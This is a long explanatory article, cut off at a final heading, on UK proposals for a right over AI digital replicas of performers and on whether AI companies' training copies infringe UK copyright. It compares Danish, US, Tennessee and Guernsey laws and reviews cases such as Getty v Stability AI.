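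Bosher proposes to deal with unequal bargaining power by making the right unwaivable and, if necessary, requiring payment whenever someone transfers it. UK law already entitles performers to a fair payment when a commercially released recording is broadcast or played in public, and a contract cannot remove this entitlement.

That protects their income better than their freedom to refuse. An actor with an unwaivable right must still be able to license a replica, or no film could use one. If she refuses, the producer can still cast somebody else. The law could help by requiring each licence to name the project and the use, and to expire, and by invalidating general permissions hidden in standard contracts. The union's agreement with Pact would require consent for each project if members approve it, and a statute could extend that rule to employers who have never negotiated with Equity. The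 British Copyright Council, which represents many parts of the creative industries, wants the government to study the effect on existing union negotiations first.

De-ageing shows how the right could work when an actor consents to the use of their likeness. In *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny*, the studio made Harrison Ford look decades younger with his agreement. Under Equity's plan, a 70-year-old British actor who agreed to appear as her 30-year-old self could license her younger likeness for one film only. If the studio, or a company that later bought it, wanted to make a prequel about the younger character, it would need a new licence and would have to pay her again.

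The studio would benefit too, because it would know what it was allowed to do and could stop a rival from claiming the same permission. A star with a good agent can already get most of this by contract. The law would make more difference to a supporting actor who has no agent willing to negotiate at length over a scan.

### Overlapping claims and lookalikes

Some opponents think existing law would be enough if people used it. In the consultation, technology companies suggested that the government first study complaints under current laws, then look to online safety, privacy and criminal law for any further protection. *Digital Replicas* (2025), by the US campaign group Public Knowledge, also recommends using existing laws instead of creating new intellectual property rights.

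That advice does not transfer well to Britain. Public Knowledge also wants to harmonise America's existing publicity rights, but Britain has none. The UK Government heard that people were making little use of the relevant legislation, apart from some use of data protection law. Better enforcement might help a few of them, but it would not help people who have no legal claim.

Mathilde Pavis, a lawyer and academic who specialises in digital cloning, suggested that the government first gather evidence on what she calls the "digital replica economy". Creative UK, which represents creative businesses, also asked for research. That is reasonable for the commercial right, since nobody has good figures for how many performers license replicas or what they earn, but the case for letting a schoolteacher object to a fake video of herself does not depend on those figures.

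A new right would also create some overlaps. A studio might own the copyright in a film while the actor owns her likeness, and both could sue over the same deepfake. The law would need to prevent a defendant from paying twice for the same loss. It would also need to make clear that showing the original film does not require a new licence from everyone in it.

Soundalikes are a more awkward problem. Scarlett Johansson turned down a request from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to use her voice. OpenAI later released a chatbot voice called Sky that sounded a lot like her, and withdrew it after her lawyers got in touch, as The A.V. Club recounts. The company said that Sky was the natural voice of a different actress it had hired.

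If that is right, two people had an interest in the voice. Johansson should be able to stop a company from imitating her, but her fame should not stop another actress who sounds like her from earning a living with her own voice. The fairest approach would be to allow a genuine coincidence but not a deliberate substitute, such as a soundalike sought out because the star refused. Equity would have to be careful, because both performers in a similar British dispute could easily be its members.

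### Makers nobody can find

In 2023 a fake video of Martin Lewis, the consumer finance journalist, promoted an investment scam on Facebook. Suppose a gang abroad makes another and posts it under a false name. This is already fraud, and the added prospect of a British civil claim will not deter the gang. Bosher acknowledges that police in Guernsey still warn of rising deepfake scams, although the island has had an image right since 2012.

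The right Equity wants would help Lewis only if he could use it against someone he could find, such as the platform, which could also pay damages. If the law required the platform to remove an unauthorised replica promptly after a valid notice, he could demand removal without proving who made the video, and sue if the platform left it up. He might also have a claim against the toolmaker if it had ignored earlier complaints about copies of him.

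Fast removal would matter more than damages, since a scam can take most of its victims' money in the first few days. A platform would also have to look for new copies of a video it had already removed, or the gang could post it again from another account. Any compensation would go to Lewis, because the right would be his. Viewers who had lost their savings would still have to rely on the police and their banks.

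## How have other countries written such a right?

Denmark's plan comes closest to what Equity wants. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, has more detailed rules on licences and takedowns, but neither was in force in early December 2026. Tennessee and Guernsey have rights in force, but few court decisions have tested them. Britain can therefore copy other countries' drafting, though it would have little evidence of how well it works.

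Several countries have relied on criminal law or labelling instead. According to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), France has made it a crime to share AI-generated content showing a person's image or words without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as AI-generated. Italy created criminal offences in 2025, and China requires labels. These laws can deter or punish offenders, but they do not give performers a right they can license.

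### Denmark's two rights

Nine Danish parties agreed in June 2025 to protect people against digital imitations. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* gave the start date as 31 March 2026, but a later draft postponed it to 1 July. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Olson's *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026) already called it a law in December, weeks before Stampe hoped it would take effect.

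Denmark's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* sets out a general right that protects everyone against realistic digital imitations of their physical characteristics, including appearance, voice and movements. A separate right protects performers and other artists against realistic imitations of their performances. The Danish culture ministry sent this draft to the European Commission before introducing the bill, and the October bill may differ in some details.

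This is close to Equity's two-part plan. Danish performers could transfer their right over imitated performances under the usual copyright rules, and organisations could manage those rights collectively. The general right is more personal, and consent under it must be specific and informed. The person can withdraw consent for future publication, although contract law still applies if they gave it as part of a deal. The publisher must prove consent.

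The audiobook narrator in the mattress advertisement might benefit from both rights. The ministry says the performers' right would cover, for example, a digital imitation of an author reading a book. An imitation of a performer giving a television interview would fall under the general right, because the performer is not performing a work.

An imitation is "realistic" if people are likely to confuse it with the real person. The ministry says that adding discreet fangs or elven ears might not remove the risk of confusion, while "neon green skin and pink eyes" probably would. A painted portrait would not count as realistic. An imitation of a distinctive voice could qualify without a face, but the narrator would have to show that her voice was distinctive enough.

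The confusion test leaves a serious gap. The ministry says the general right would not normally cover an imitation clearly labelled as digital, so the teacher in the labelled supermarket video would probably have no claim. Equity should not copy this part of the Danish design, because labelling a replica as fake gives the person imitated no control over it.

The draft covers only making an imitation available to the public, so someone could still show one at a private party. The letter's demand is broader because it also covers creating replicas. But the draft does not require malice or even intent, so a company that carelessly published a replica without permission could be liable.

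### Satire and takedowns in Denmark

The general right has an exception for imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of society or people in power. The exception does not apply if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the same exception and limit in the October bill.

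The exception would protect the comedy programme with the singing minister, but probably not the person who reposted ten seconds of the sketch as news. Protection would depend partly on how clearly each version appears to be a joke, and politicians would have to tolerate more than private citizens. Stampe accepts that deciding what the exception covers will be difficult and wants the courts to do it. She has a personal interest because someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appears to speak.

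Both rights would last for 50 years after the person's death. People could claim compensation in the civil courts, but breaching the general right would not be a crime. For most victims, the main benefit would be faster removal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can notify platforms of illegal content. A notice must give a precise and well-supported explanation of why the content is illegal (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Without a specific right, a victim might have to explain defamation or data protection law. Under the Danish plan, the victim would mainly have to explain that the imitation is realistic and that they did not agree to it.

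Denmark's culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, says the DSA supervisor and the Commission can fine a platform that fails in its duties, including by ignoring a notice. But the EU rules set no general 48-hour deadline for removal. The Danish rules would also apply only in Denmark, so a video removed there could remain visible in Britain.

British performers would get less protection than Danish ones. The general right covers people of every nationality, but the performers' right in the draft covers only nationals or residents of the European Economic Area, which the UK has left. Judi Dench could object to a realistic imitation of her voice in Denmark, but she would not have the separate right over imitations of her performances unless she lived in the area.

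Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar, called the Danish approach the "right idea, wrong legal framework". An MP put that criticism to the minister in a question published by the Danish parliament (Folketinget, 2025). The MP pointed out that copyright traditionally helps people share and sell creative work through licences, whereas the bill is meant to stop people sharing imitations.

The objection is fair, but how strong it is depends on the wording. The ministry answered part of it by making the general right depend on personal consent. It also argued that the right suited the Copyright Act because the Act already governs much of the material used to make imitations. The European Commission sent comments on the draft on 3 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* describes these comments as an opinion. Under the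 EU procedure, Denmark had to take them into account as far as possible, but they were not a veto.

Copying the Danish text would not be enough to make British platforms remove replicas. The Danish plan relies on EU law that covers content that breaches civil law, whereas the main duties in Britain's Online Safety Act depend on criminal offences. A British right would therefore need its own takedown rules, which could be modelled on those in the American bill.

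### The NO FAKES Act

Members of both parties introduced the current NO FAKES Act in the Senate and the House of Representatives in April 2025. It had not become law by early December 2026. If it has not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to introduce it again.

The bill, as introduced, would give everyone, including private individuals, a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. To count as a replica, a work must be computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person. It must also show something the person did not perform, or materially change the fundamental character of something they did. Ordinary remixing and remastering with the copyright owner's permission would not count.

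The definition is narrower than Equity's because it does not list movements or mannerisms. On labelled fakes, it is stronger than the Danish draft because a defendant could not escape liability by adding a disclaimer or disclosing the use of AI. The labelled video of the teacher could therefore infringe her right, unless it qualified as parody or fell under another exception.

The licensing rules address the risk that performers will sign their identities away. A living person could license the right but not sell it outright. A licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and last no more than ten years. Licences for children would need court approval, last no more than five years and end when the child turned 18. These limits would not apply to a licence governed by a union agreement that already covers replicas.

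A ten-year licence is still long enough that a young actor could agree to a broad list of uses for her first major role and remain bound by it after she became famous. Jennifer Rothman, an American law professor who specialises in publicity rights, has warned that replica laws can let other people control someone's identity. The NO FAKES Act reduces that danger by barring people from selling the right during their lifetime, but an exclusive ten-year licence can have much the same effect as a sale while it lasts. Consent for each project, as in Equity's proposed agreement with Pact, would protect actors better.

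The right would last for ten years after death. Heirs or other owners could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they showed that they had recently used the person's voice or likeness in public. This is a sensible compromise because a company that actively licenses a dead film star could keep the right, while most people's likenesses would become free to use much sooner than under the Danish draft.

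The bill has exceptions for news, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and documentary or biographical works. They do not cover sexually explicit replicas, and a documentary must not mislead viewers into thinking the replica is authentic. The Motion Picture Association has supported the NO FAKES Act, though it warned the British government about the effect of even a narrow law on free expression. The studios apparently object only to a replica right without exceptions they can rely on.

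A platform that received a valid notice would have to remove or disable access to the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible. Larger services that host users' uploads would also have to look for further copies using a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. This would help Martin Lewis against reposted copies of a scam. Exact matching would miss some edited versions, but looser matching could block a news report containing part of the fake.

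The bill also has a procedure for making a service identify the person who uploaded a replica. That would help the narrator, who cannot sue an advertiser without knowing who it is. It would also create a risk for anyone who anonymously posted a parody of a powerful person.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, thinks the bill would encourage platforms to remove lawful speech and rely on crude filters. A platform could avoid most of the legal risk by removing material, while keeping it up might lead to a lawsuit. People who knowingly make false claims could owe damages, but a comedian whose video was removed during an election would want it back within hours. The bill lacks a simple counter-notice process like the one in American copyright law, which lets an uploader dispute a removal without first going to court, and Britain should include one in its own law.

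Victims could seek court orders and compensation. The minimum award against an individual would be $5,000 for each work containing an unauthorised replica, and companies could owe much more. A fixed award like this would make the narrator's claim worth bringing. A company could also be liable for a tool designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specific people. That rule would mostly not cover general-purpose image and video generators.

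Hollywood kept pressing for legislation during 2026. SAG-AFTRA published a letter with 16,000 signatures in June, and Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency Creative Artists Agency (CAA), called for legislation in an article in November. Some technology companies also endorse the bill. CAA has a commercial interest because it runs a service that scans clients and stores their digital likenesses. That does not make its case wrong, but an agency that expects to license replicas may care more than someone outside the industry about whether the right can be sold or licensed.

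### Tennessee and New York

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which expanded a 1984 state law, has been in force since 1 July 2024. It gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. A voice includes a simulation that listeners can readily identify as a particular person's, so an AI clone can infringe the right even if it contains no recording of that person.

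Someone can infringe the right by knowingly publishing a person's voice or likeness without permission. A company can also be liable for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce such unauthorised copies. News, commentary, satire, parody and some portrayals of real people are exempt to the extent that the US Constitution protects the use. The Act does not set up a notice-and-takedown system.

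Under the Tennessee law, performers can get court orders, damages and a share of the infringer's profits, and some infringements are minor crimes. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on a singer's behalf. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, the Tennessee law allows a living person to transfer the right outright. The right lasts for ten years after death and can continue for as long as somebody keeps using it commercially.

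Rothman and other critics think the Act is too broad. In November 2025, for example, Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under the Act, alleging that an advertisement used a tribute singer to imitate Cash. The singer was human, so the case did not involve a digital replica. A British law with similar wording could affect the impressionists Equity represents.

The most useful early ruling on AI voices came from New York, under an older law. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded material for clients they found on the freelance website Fiverr. They said the clients had promised to use it only for limited purposes, such as research. The actors later discovered that the AI company Lovo was selling clones of their voices under other names.

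In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed their trade mark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let their claims under New York's civil rights and consumer protection laws continue. That pattern closely matches the narrator's difficulties in Britain. The ruling showed that a law protecting the voice itself can keep a working performer's case from being dismissed at the first stage, though it did not decide whether Lovo was liable.

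California has a more modest rule that Britain could adopt even without a personality right. Since January 2025, state law has barred companies from enforcing some contract terms that let them use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. The bar applies if the contract does not describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and the performer had neither a lawyer nor suitable union representation in the negotiations. It would help an actor faced with a vague replica clause, but not someone whose face a stranger had copied.

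### Guernsey's register

Guernsey is a self-governing island in the Channel and is not part of the UK. Its image right took effect in December 2012 and works more like a trade mark. A person must first register a "personality", and can then add specific images to the registration. An "image" can be the person's name, voice, appearance, gestures or mannerisms, so Guernsey's list is closer to the letter's than the American lists are.

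A registered owner can license or sell the right. They can sue anyone who uses a protected image without permission for commercial purposes or financial gain, and can seek damages or an order to stop. The law makes exceptions for news reporting, satire and other fair uses. A personality's registration lasts ten years and can be renewed indefinitely, while each registered image must be renewed every three years. People can also register someone who died within the previous hundred years.

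Companies and fictional characters can also qualify, so the system is far from a personal right to object to a deepfake. It suits a footballer who wants to organise sponsorship deals, but the schoolteacher is unlikely to have registered before somebody made a fake video of her. Even if she had, a malicious video made for no financial gain would not infringe the right.

Few people appear to have used the register, and Guernsey's courts have made no prominent ruling on an AI replica. The island's small size is one reason. British courts do not have to enforce a right registered there, so a celebrity whose audience is mostly in Britain gains little from registering. The low take-up is a good argument against requiring registration. People cannot predict when they will need the right, and those with the least money would be the least likely to register. Low take-up in Guernsey does not prove,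 however, that a British right would fail.

### What Britain could copy

The best British law would probably combine Denmark's separate rights for performers and everyone else with the NO FAKES Act's ban on selling the right outright during a person's lifetime. It would also need that bill's takedown duty, with a quick way for users to dispute a removal. Guernsey's list of mannerisms could help define a likeness, but Guernsey's registration and commercial-use requirements would exclude many of the people the letter is supposed to protect.

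No useful takedown figures exist yet for any of these laws and bills. The Danish right and the NO FAKES Act were not in force by early December 2026, and Tennessee and Guernsey have no takedown system of this kind.

| Feature | Denmark | NO FAKES Act | Tennessee | Guernsey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Bill introduced in October; not yet in effect | Bill in Congress; not law | In force since July 2024 | In force since December 2012 |
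| Who has protection | Everyone, with an extra right for performers and artists | Everyone | Everyone | Registered people, companies and characters |
| What counts | Realistic imitation of appearance, voice or movements, or of a performance | Highly realistic, identifiable replica of voice or visual likeness | Unauthorised name, photograph, voice or likeness, including a simulated voice | Commercial use of a protected image, including voice or mannerisms |
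| Main exceptions | Satire, parody and social criticism, unless dangerous misinformation | News, criticism, satire, parody, documentary and biography | News, commentary, satire and parody, where constitutionally protected | News, satire and other fair uses |
| Sale or licence | Performers can transfer their right; the general right depends on personal consent | Licences of up to ten years; no sale during life | Sale or licence | Sale or licence |
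| Duration | 50 years after death | Ten years after death, renewable up to 70 | Ten years after death, then while in commercial use | Ten-year registration, renewable indefinitely |
| Remedies | Compensation and removal | Court orders and damages, with fixed minimum awards | Court orders, damages and profits; some criminal penalties | Court orders and damages |
| Platform duties | Handle notices under the EU's Digital Services Act | Remove replicas after notice; some services must also block matching copies | No takedown system | No takedown system |
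| Closeness to Equity's plan | Closest overall, but weak on labelled replicas | Closest on licensing, but omits mannerisms | Strong on voices, but allows outright sale | Includes mannerisms, but requires registration and commercial use |

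## Did AI companies take creative work unlawfully, as the letter says?

AI companies have copied enormous amounts of creative work to train their models, often without permission and sometimes from pirate websites. It is much less certain that they broke UK copyright law. Most of the copying appears to have happened abroad, and the main British court case ended without deciding whether training is lawful.

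### Theft and infringement

The signatories accuse AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works", with "complete disregard for longstanding UK copyright laws". The passage beneath the letter on Megaphone UK uses a milder phrase, "helping themselves".

Fleming was already using the angrier phrase in 2025. In *This isn’t innovation, it’s exploitation*, written for Morning Star around the time of that year's Trades Union Congress, he said companies were training AI models on Equity members' "likenesses, their voices, their performances".

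The accusation combines a factual claim, that companies copied creative works in bulk without permission, with a legal claim, that UK law forbade it. The relevant wrong is copyright infringement, which owners usually pursue in the civil courts. "Theft" is not quite the right word, because in English law a thief must intend to deprive the owner of the property permanently, and a studio still has its film after somebody copies it. But the film industry's own advertisements called piracy stealing for years, so dismissing the letter over the word would be pedantic.

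### How training copies a work

A company that wants to train a video generator on an episode of a British television drama first downloads the episode, which puts a complete copy on its servers. It then cuts the episode into clips, resizes them and pairs them with written descriptions. Software may also compress each clip into numbers that represent its main shapes and textures instead of every pixel.

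During training, the software adds random noise to these numbers and the model predicts the noise. After each attempt, the software slightly adjusts the model's settings, called weights, to reduce the error. After a vast number of attempts on different material, the model can turn pure noise into a new video. A text model learns from a script in a similar way, by predicting the next word.

The downloaded file is plainly a copy of the episode, and the compressed version may be one too. In the UK Government's example, a compressed drawing of a cartoon mouse is still a copy, however heavy the compression, if it keeps the creative choices that distinguish that mouse from any other.

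The weights are harder to classify. An early version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by the London company Stability AI, was a file of about four gigabytes and was trained on roughly two billion pictures. That leaves about two bytes per picture, far too little to store them all.

A model can still memorise a work that appears many times in its training data. In 2023 a team led by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini got Stable Diffusion to reproduce about a hundred of its training pictures almost exactly. The team had prompted it with the captions of 350,000 pictures that had many duplicates in the training data, so this kind of copying was rare. But it is more likely with famous works, because the internet has more copies of them.

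### What is in the training sets

The evidence is best for books. According to the UK Government, several developers used the Pile, a collection of text that included a set of pirated books called Books3. Court records in the United States revealed copying on a larger scale. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal judge found that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had stored more than seven million pirated books. Anthropic had downloaded most of them from two pirate libraries.

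The use of pictures is also well documented. The LAION datasets, which a German non-profit assembled, consist of billions of links to pictures on the internet, with a caption for each. LAION does not host the pictures, so each developer has to download its own copies. Stability accepted in court that its training data included some pictures from the photo agency Getty Images (Lewis Silkin, 2025). This would have been hard to deny, because some versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with a garbled Getty watermark.

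For film and television, the public evidence is mostly about dialogue. In November 2024, the journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that companies including Apple, Anthropic and Meta had used a dataset of subtitles from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. The subtitles contain the screenwriters' words but not the actors' delivery.

The research dataset VoxCeleb comes closer to the performers' complaint. Researchers at the University of Oxford built it from YouTube interviews to help computers recognise speakers, and its larger version contains more than a million short clips of about 6,000 celebrities speaking. In 2019 a team at Samsung used the clips to train a system that could animate a person's face from a few photographs. This is direct evidence that recordings of well-known people helped to build replica technology, though in published research and not a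 commercial product.

The public knows less about the recordings used to train today's commercial voice and video models. Developers rarely publish a full list of what they trained on, so most of the available information comes from lawsuits, journalists and datasets that anyone can download. Alibaba is unlikely to have commissioned all of its five million hours of speech from voice artists, since the recordings would take about 570 years to play, but some of them could be under licence or free to use.

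The letter also makes no exception for companies that pay. Getty told the government that it licenses pictures for AI training and allocates a share of the fees to all the licensed content. Reddit has agreed to let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts. Still, the signatories are right that companies have copied creative work on an industrial scale without permission. This is very likely true of performances too, though the evidence for them is weaker.

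### What UK copyright law forbids

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, copying all or a substantial part of a work without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. The rule covers digital copies, even if no one ever looks at them. A company that downloads a film in Britain to train a model therefore needs a licence or an exception, even if the model never produces anything resembling the film.

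Developers have relied on two narrow exceptions. One, introduced in 2014, covers text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material. It allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it only for non-commercial research, and they must acknowledge the source where practical. The exception might protect a university team that builds a dataset like VoxCeleb, but a company that trains a product for sale could not use it.

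Companies might use research to get round the rule. The publisher RELX asked the government for clearer guidance that anyone who commercialises a model trained under the research exception must first get licences from the copyright owners.

The other exception covers temporary copies, such as those a web browser makes to display a page. The copy must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of its own. Its only purpose must be to transmit the work over a network or to allow a lawful use of it. The exception could cover some of the fleeting copies a computer makes during training, but it is unlikely to cover a stored collection of films that a developer has downloaded, sorted and kept for months because of its commercial value.

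Britain also has no equivalent of fair use, the flexible American defence that lets courts excuse copying they consider fair. So a company in Manchester that downloaded ten thousand television dramas without a licence to train a commercial video model would very probably infringe copyright as soon as it saved the files.

But the company could rent computers in Virginia and make all the copies there. Copyright is territorial, meaning the law of the country where the copying happens normally applies. American law would therefore govern the copies, even though the dramas, the company and most of its customers were British. Large AI companies told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States.

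UK law therefore has most effect on small firms that further train foreign models in Britain on specialist material, because they are less able to move the work abroad. It largely does not reach the companies that copied the most. The signatories' phrase "complete disregard" does not describe those companies' conduct very well, since a company that chooses where to train partly because of copyright law has paid attention to it.

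### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty's case against Stability was the first to test these rules in a British court. Getty alleged that Stability had infringed copyright by training Stable Diffusion on its photographs, that the model's pictures copied some of them, and that the model itself was an infringing copy. It also said Stability had infringed its trade marks and database rights.

Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial in June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty accepted it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, although Stability is a London company. The database claim depended on the same evidence, so it ended too. Getty also dropped its claim about the model's pictures after Stability blocked the requests that had produced them.

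The judge, Joanna Smith, later formally dismissed the abandoned claims in a short judgment on 16 December in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), because Getty had pursued them to closing submissions "at vast expense". She insisted that her order explain the circumstances, so that no one could later suggest the court had decided those claims. The judgment therefore does not support either side on whether training in Britain without a licence is lawful.

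Getty's remaining argument was that the Stable Diffusion model was itself an "infringing copy" of its photographs. UK law prohibits importing or dealing in an infringing copy if the person knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, and Getty said that training the model in the UK would have required copying its photographs.

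Smith rejected the argument in her main High Court ruling on 4 November, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). She accepted that an "article" could be intangible, so a downloaded model could in principle be an infringing copy. But the model had to have contained a copy of a work at some point, and she found that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. She called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived" (quoted in Sookman, 2025). Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim, over watermarks in pictures generated by versions of the model that Stability has since retired.

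Getty has appealed on the meaning of "infringing copy". Smith herself gave permission in December 2025, because the point was new and "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. The court does not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026.

Both readings of the law have odd consequences. Under Smith's reading, a company can train a model abroad on copies of every photograph in Getty's archive and lawfully send it to Britain, provided the model contains none of the photographs. Under Getty's reading, a file can be an infringing copy of a photograph without containing any trace of it. Getty's reading would do more to stop companies avoiding UK law, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "copy".

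Lewis Silkin points out that if Getty wins, every generative model trained on unlicensed copyright material might infringe when someone downloads it in the UK. But many popular AI services keep the model on a server, often in another country, and send users only the text, picture or video they asked for. It would be harder to argue that the companies running these services had imported anything, so even a victory for Getty might not affect the largest of them.

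The result could also be different for another model. A Munich court held that song lyrics an OpenAI model had reproduced were evidence that the model had memorised the songs. The Publishers Association has told the British government about a model that repeated text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. A copyright owner with such evidence could argue that the model contains a copy, even under Smith's interpretation.

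### American courts and the Anthropic settlement

Because so much AI training happens in the United States, fair use matters more to many British creators than the 1988 Act does. American judges decide whether a use is fair by considering the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. By March 2026 copyright owners had reportedly brought more than 70 cases against AI developers, most of them involving fair use.

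Two federal judges in California ruled on the use of books to train AI in June 2025. In the Anthropic case, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use because it turned them into something very different, but that fair use did not cover the permanent library Anthropic had built from pirated copies. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not produced enough evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training on copyright books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

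Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It covered about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. It covered far fewer than seven million books partly because many of the files were duplicates and only books with a timely US copyright registration qualified.

The Anthropic settlement is the best evidence for the word "theft", since the company downloaded pirated copies of the books instead of buying them. But Anthropic paid because of how it had acquired the books. Judge Alsup had already ruled in its favour on training, so the settlement does not show that training on a book is unlawful in the US, let alone in the UK.

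The first American appeal court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, had infringed copyright in material from its rival Westlaw (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). The material included 2,243 headnotes, short summaries of points in court decisions. In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), Brinsa emphasises that Ross had trained its system to compete with Westlaw.

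The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so other judges may not follow it for chatbots or image generators. Its reasoning could still help some performers. A company that trains a voice model on audiobooks, then sells the model to audiobook publishers as a cheap replacement for narrators, is in a similar position to Ross. The comparison is weaker for a company whose general chatbot was trained on the same books.

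AI companies argue that a model learns from a work without taking the part that copyright protects. Anyone may use the facts, ideas and general techniques in a novel, since copyright covers only how the author expressed them. In its response to the British consultation, Google said generative models were "not databases or information retrieval systems" and described what they store as "learned relationships".

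The argument is reasonable for the finished model, at least when the model has not memorised anything, and Smith accepted something close to it. But it does not cover the copies the company made beforehand. Unlike a student reading a library book, a company has to copy every work it trains on. In Britain, that copying needs a licence or an exception, while in America the company has to persuade a court that it was fair.

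### The opt-out proposal

On 17 December 2024 the government proposed to make much commercial AI training in Britain lawful. Its preferred plan, an opt-out system similar to the EU's, would let developers copy any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had reserved their rights in a form that software could read. One existing method is robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone.

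The government would have had little need to propose this if commercial training without a licence were already lawful in Britain. Fleming wrote that the opt-out would "essentially legalise this theft". He was right that the plan would have permitted copying that the law now forbids, but he exaggerated, because it would not have covered pirated books or any work whose owner had opted out.

An opt-out would have been particularly awkward for actors, because the studio would usually have made the decision. Clips of a film also appear on fan pages and video sites that neither the studio nor the actor controls. Some respondents asked what would happen if one owner of a work opted out and another did not, as could easily happen with a song or a television programme.

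The government received 11,520 responses. Only 3% supported the opt-out, while 81% wanted the law to require a licence in every case and 10% wanted no change. Many people sent template answers written by campaigning organisations, so these figures are not equivalent to an opinion poll, but they do show how well creative workers had organised.

Many developers also disliked the plan. Creators feared that opting out would be so difficult that few would manage it, leaving companies free to use almost everything, while several AI companies feared that it would be so easy that too little material would be left to train on. OpenAI also worried that it might have to check for new opt-outs, remove works and retrain each time it built a model. The government could not tell whether too few or too many creators would opt out, and either way companies could still train in America.

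The argument moved to Parliament in 2025, when the government was trying to pass the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Members of the House of Lords, led by the film director Beeban Kidron, repeatedly amended the bill to require AI companies to disclose the copyright works they had used. The government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove these amendments. In May more than 400 artists, including Ian McKellen, signed an open letter to the prime minister supporting Kidron's amendments.

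The two Houses eventually compromised (Slaughter and May, 2026). The bill passed in June without requiring AI companies to disclose anything, and the government agreed to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects by 18 March 2026. After months of votes, Kidron's supporters had won a modest concession that obliged ministers to return to the subject by that date.

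Ministers had begun to retreat from the opt-out by then. On the day of the deadline, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", as Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reported. She did not rule out reviving the opt-out, but creative workers had won the main argument of the previous fifteen months. The timing of the letter's theft charge is therefore slightly curious, because no proposal to relax the law was actively moving forward by November 2026.

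### What has replaced it

No new law has replaced the opt-out. SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* aptly called the government's position a "lack of an approach". In its March report, the government said it would gather more evidence, follow court cases abroad and leave the licensing market alone for now. It also promised to work with companies and experts on best practice for disclosing training material, which could inform a later law.

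Some campaigners wanted more than best practice. Edward Phelan started a parliamentary petition, *Protect creators' rights*, to ask for developers to be legally required to disclose the copyright works they train on. It gained more than 10,000 signatures. On 27 August 2026 the government replied that it would consider disclosure as part of a wider review of how creators can control their work.

In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, was still asking when that review would appear. She also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, because a reorganisation of government departments had left this unclear.

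Disclosure matters because creators cannot demand payment without knowing that a company used their work. Getty's experience shows that finding out can be expensive. Getty is a large company and its watermark was on the evidence, but it still could not prove where the training had happened. A freelance illustrator or a small theatre company would have much less chance of proving it.

Meanwhile, some copyright owners are making deals. The Independent Publishers' Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. The Creators' Rights Alliance said few deals had benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small.

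The government also decided not to apply UK copyright law to models trained abroad, for now. Some copyright owners had asked for this, and it would have addressed the largest weakness in the present law. Ministers feared that AI companies would withdraw their models from Britain or release them late, which would hurt the many British firms that build on them. That risk is real, but nobody knows how large it is. Without such a rule, even if the UK required a licence in every case, as 81% of respondents wanted, companies could avoid the requirement by training abroad.

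In December 2025 an Indian government department proposed a different solution, a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had accessed lawfully but require them to pay. A public body would collect the money and pass it on through royalty societies. A similar scheme could bring British creators some income, but it would not give them the right to refuse, and consent is one of Equity's main demands.

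### Paying for training and stopping replicas

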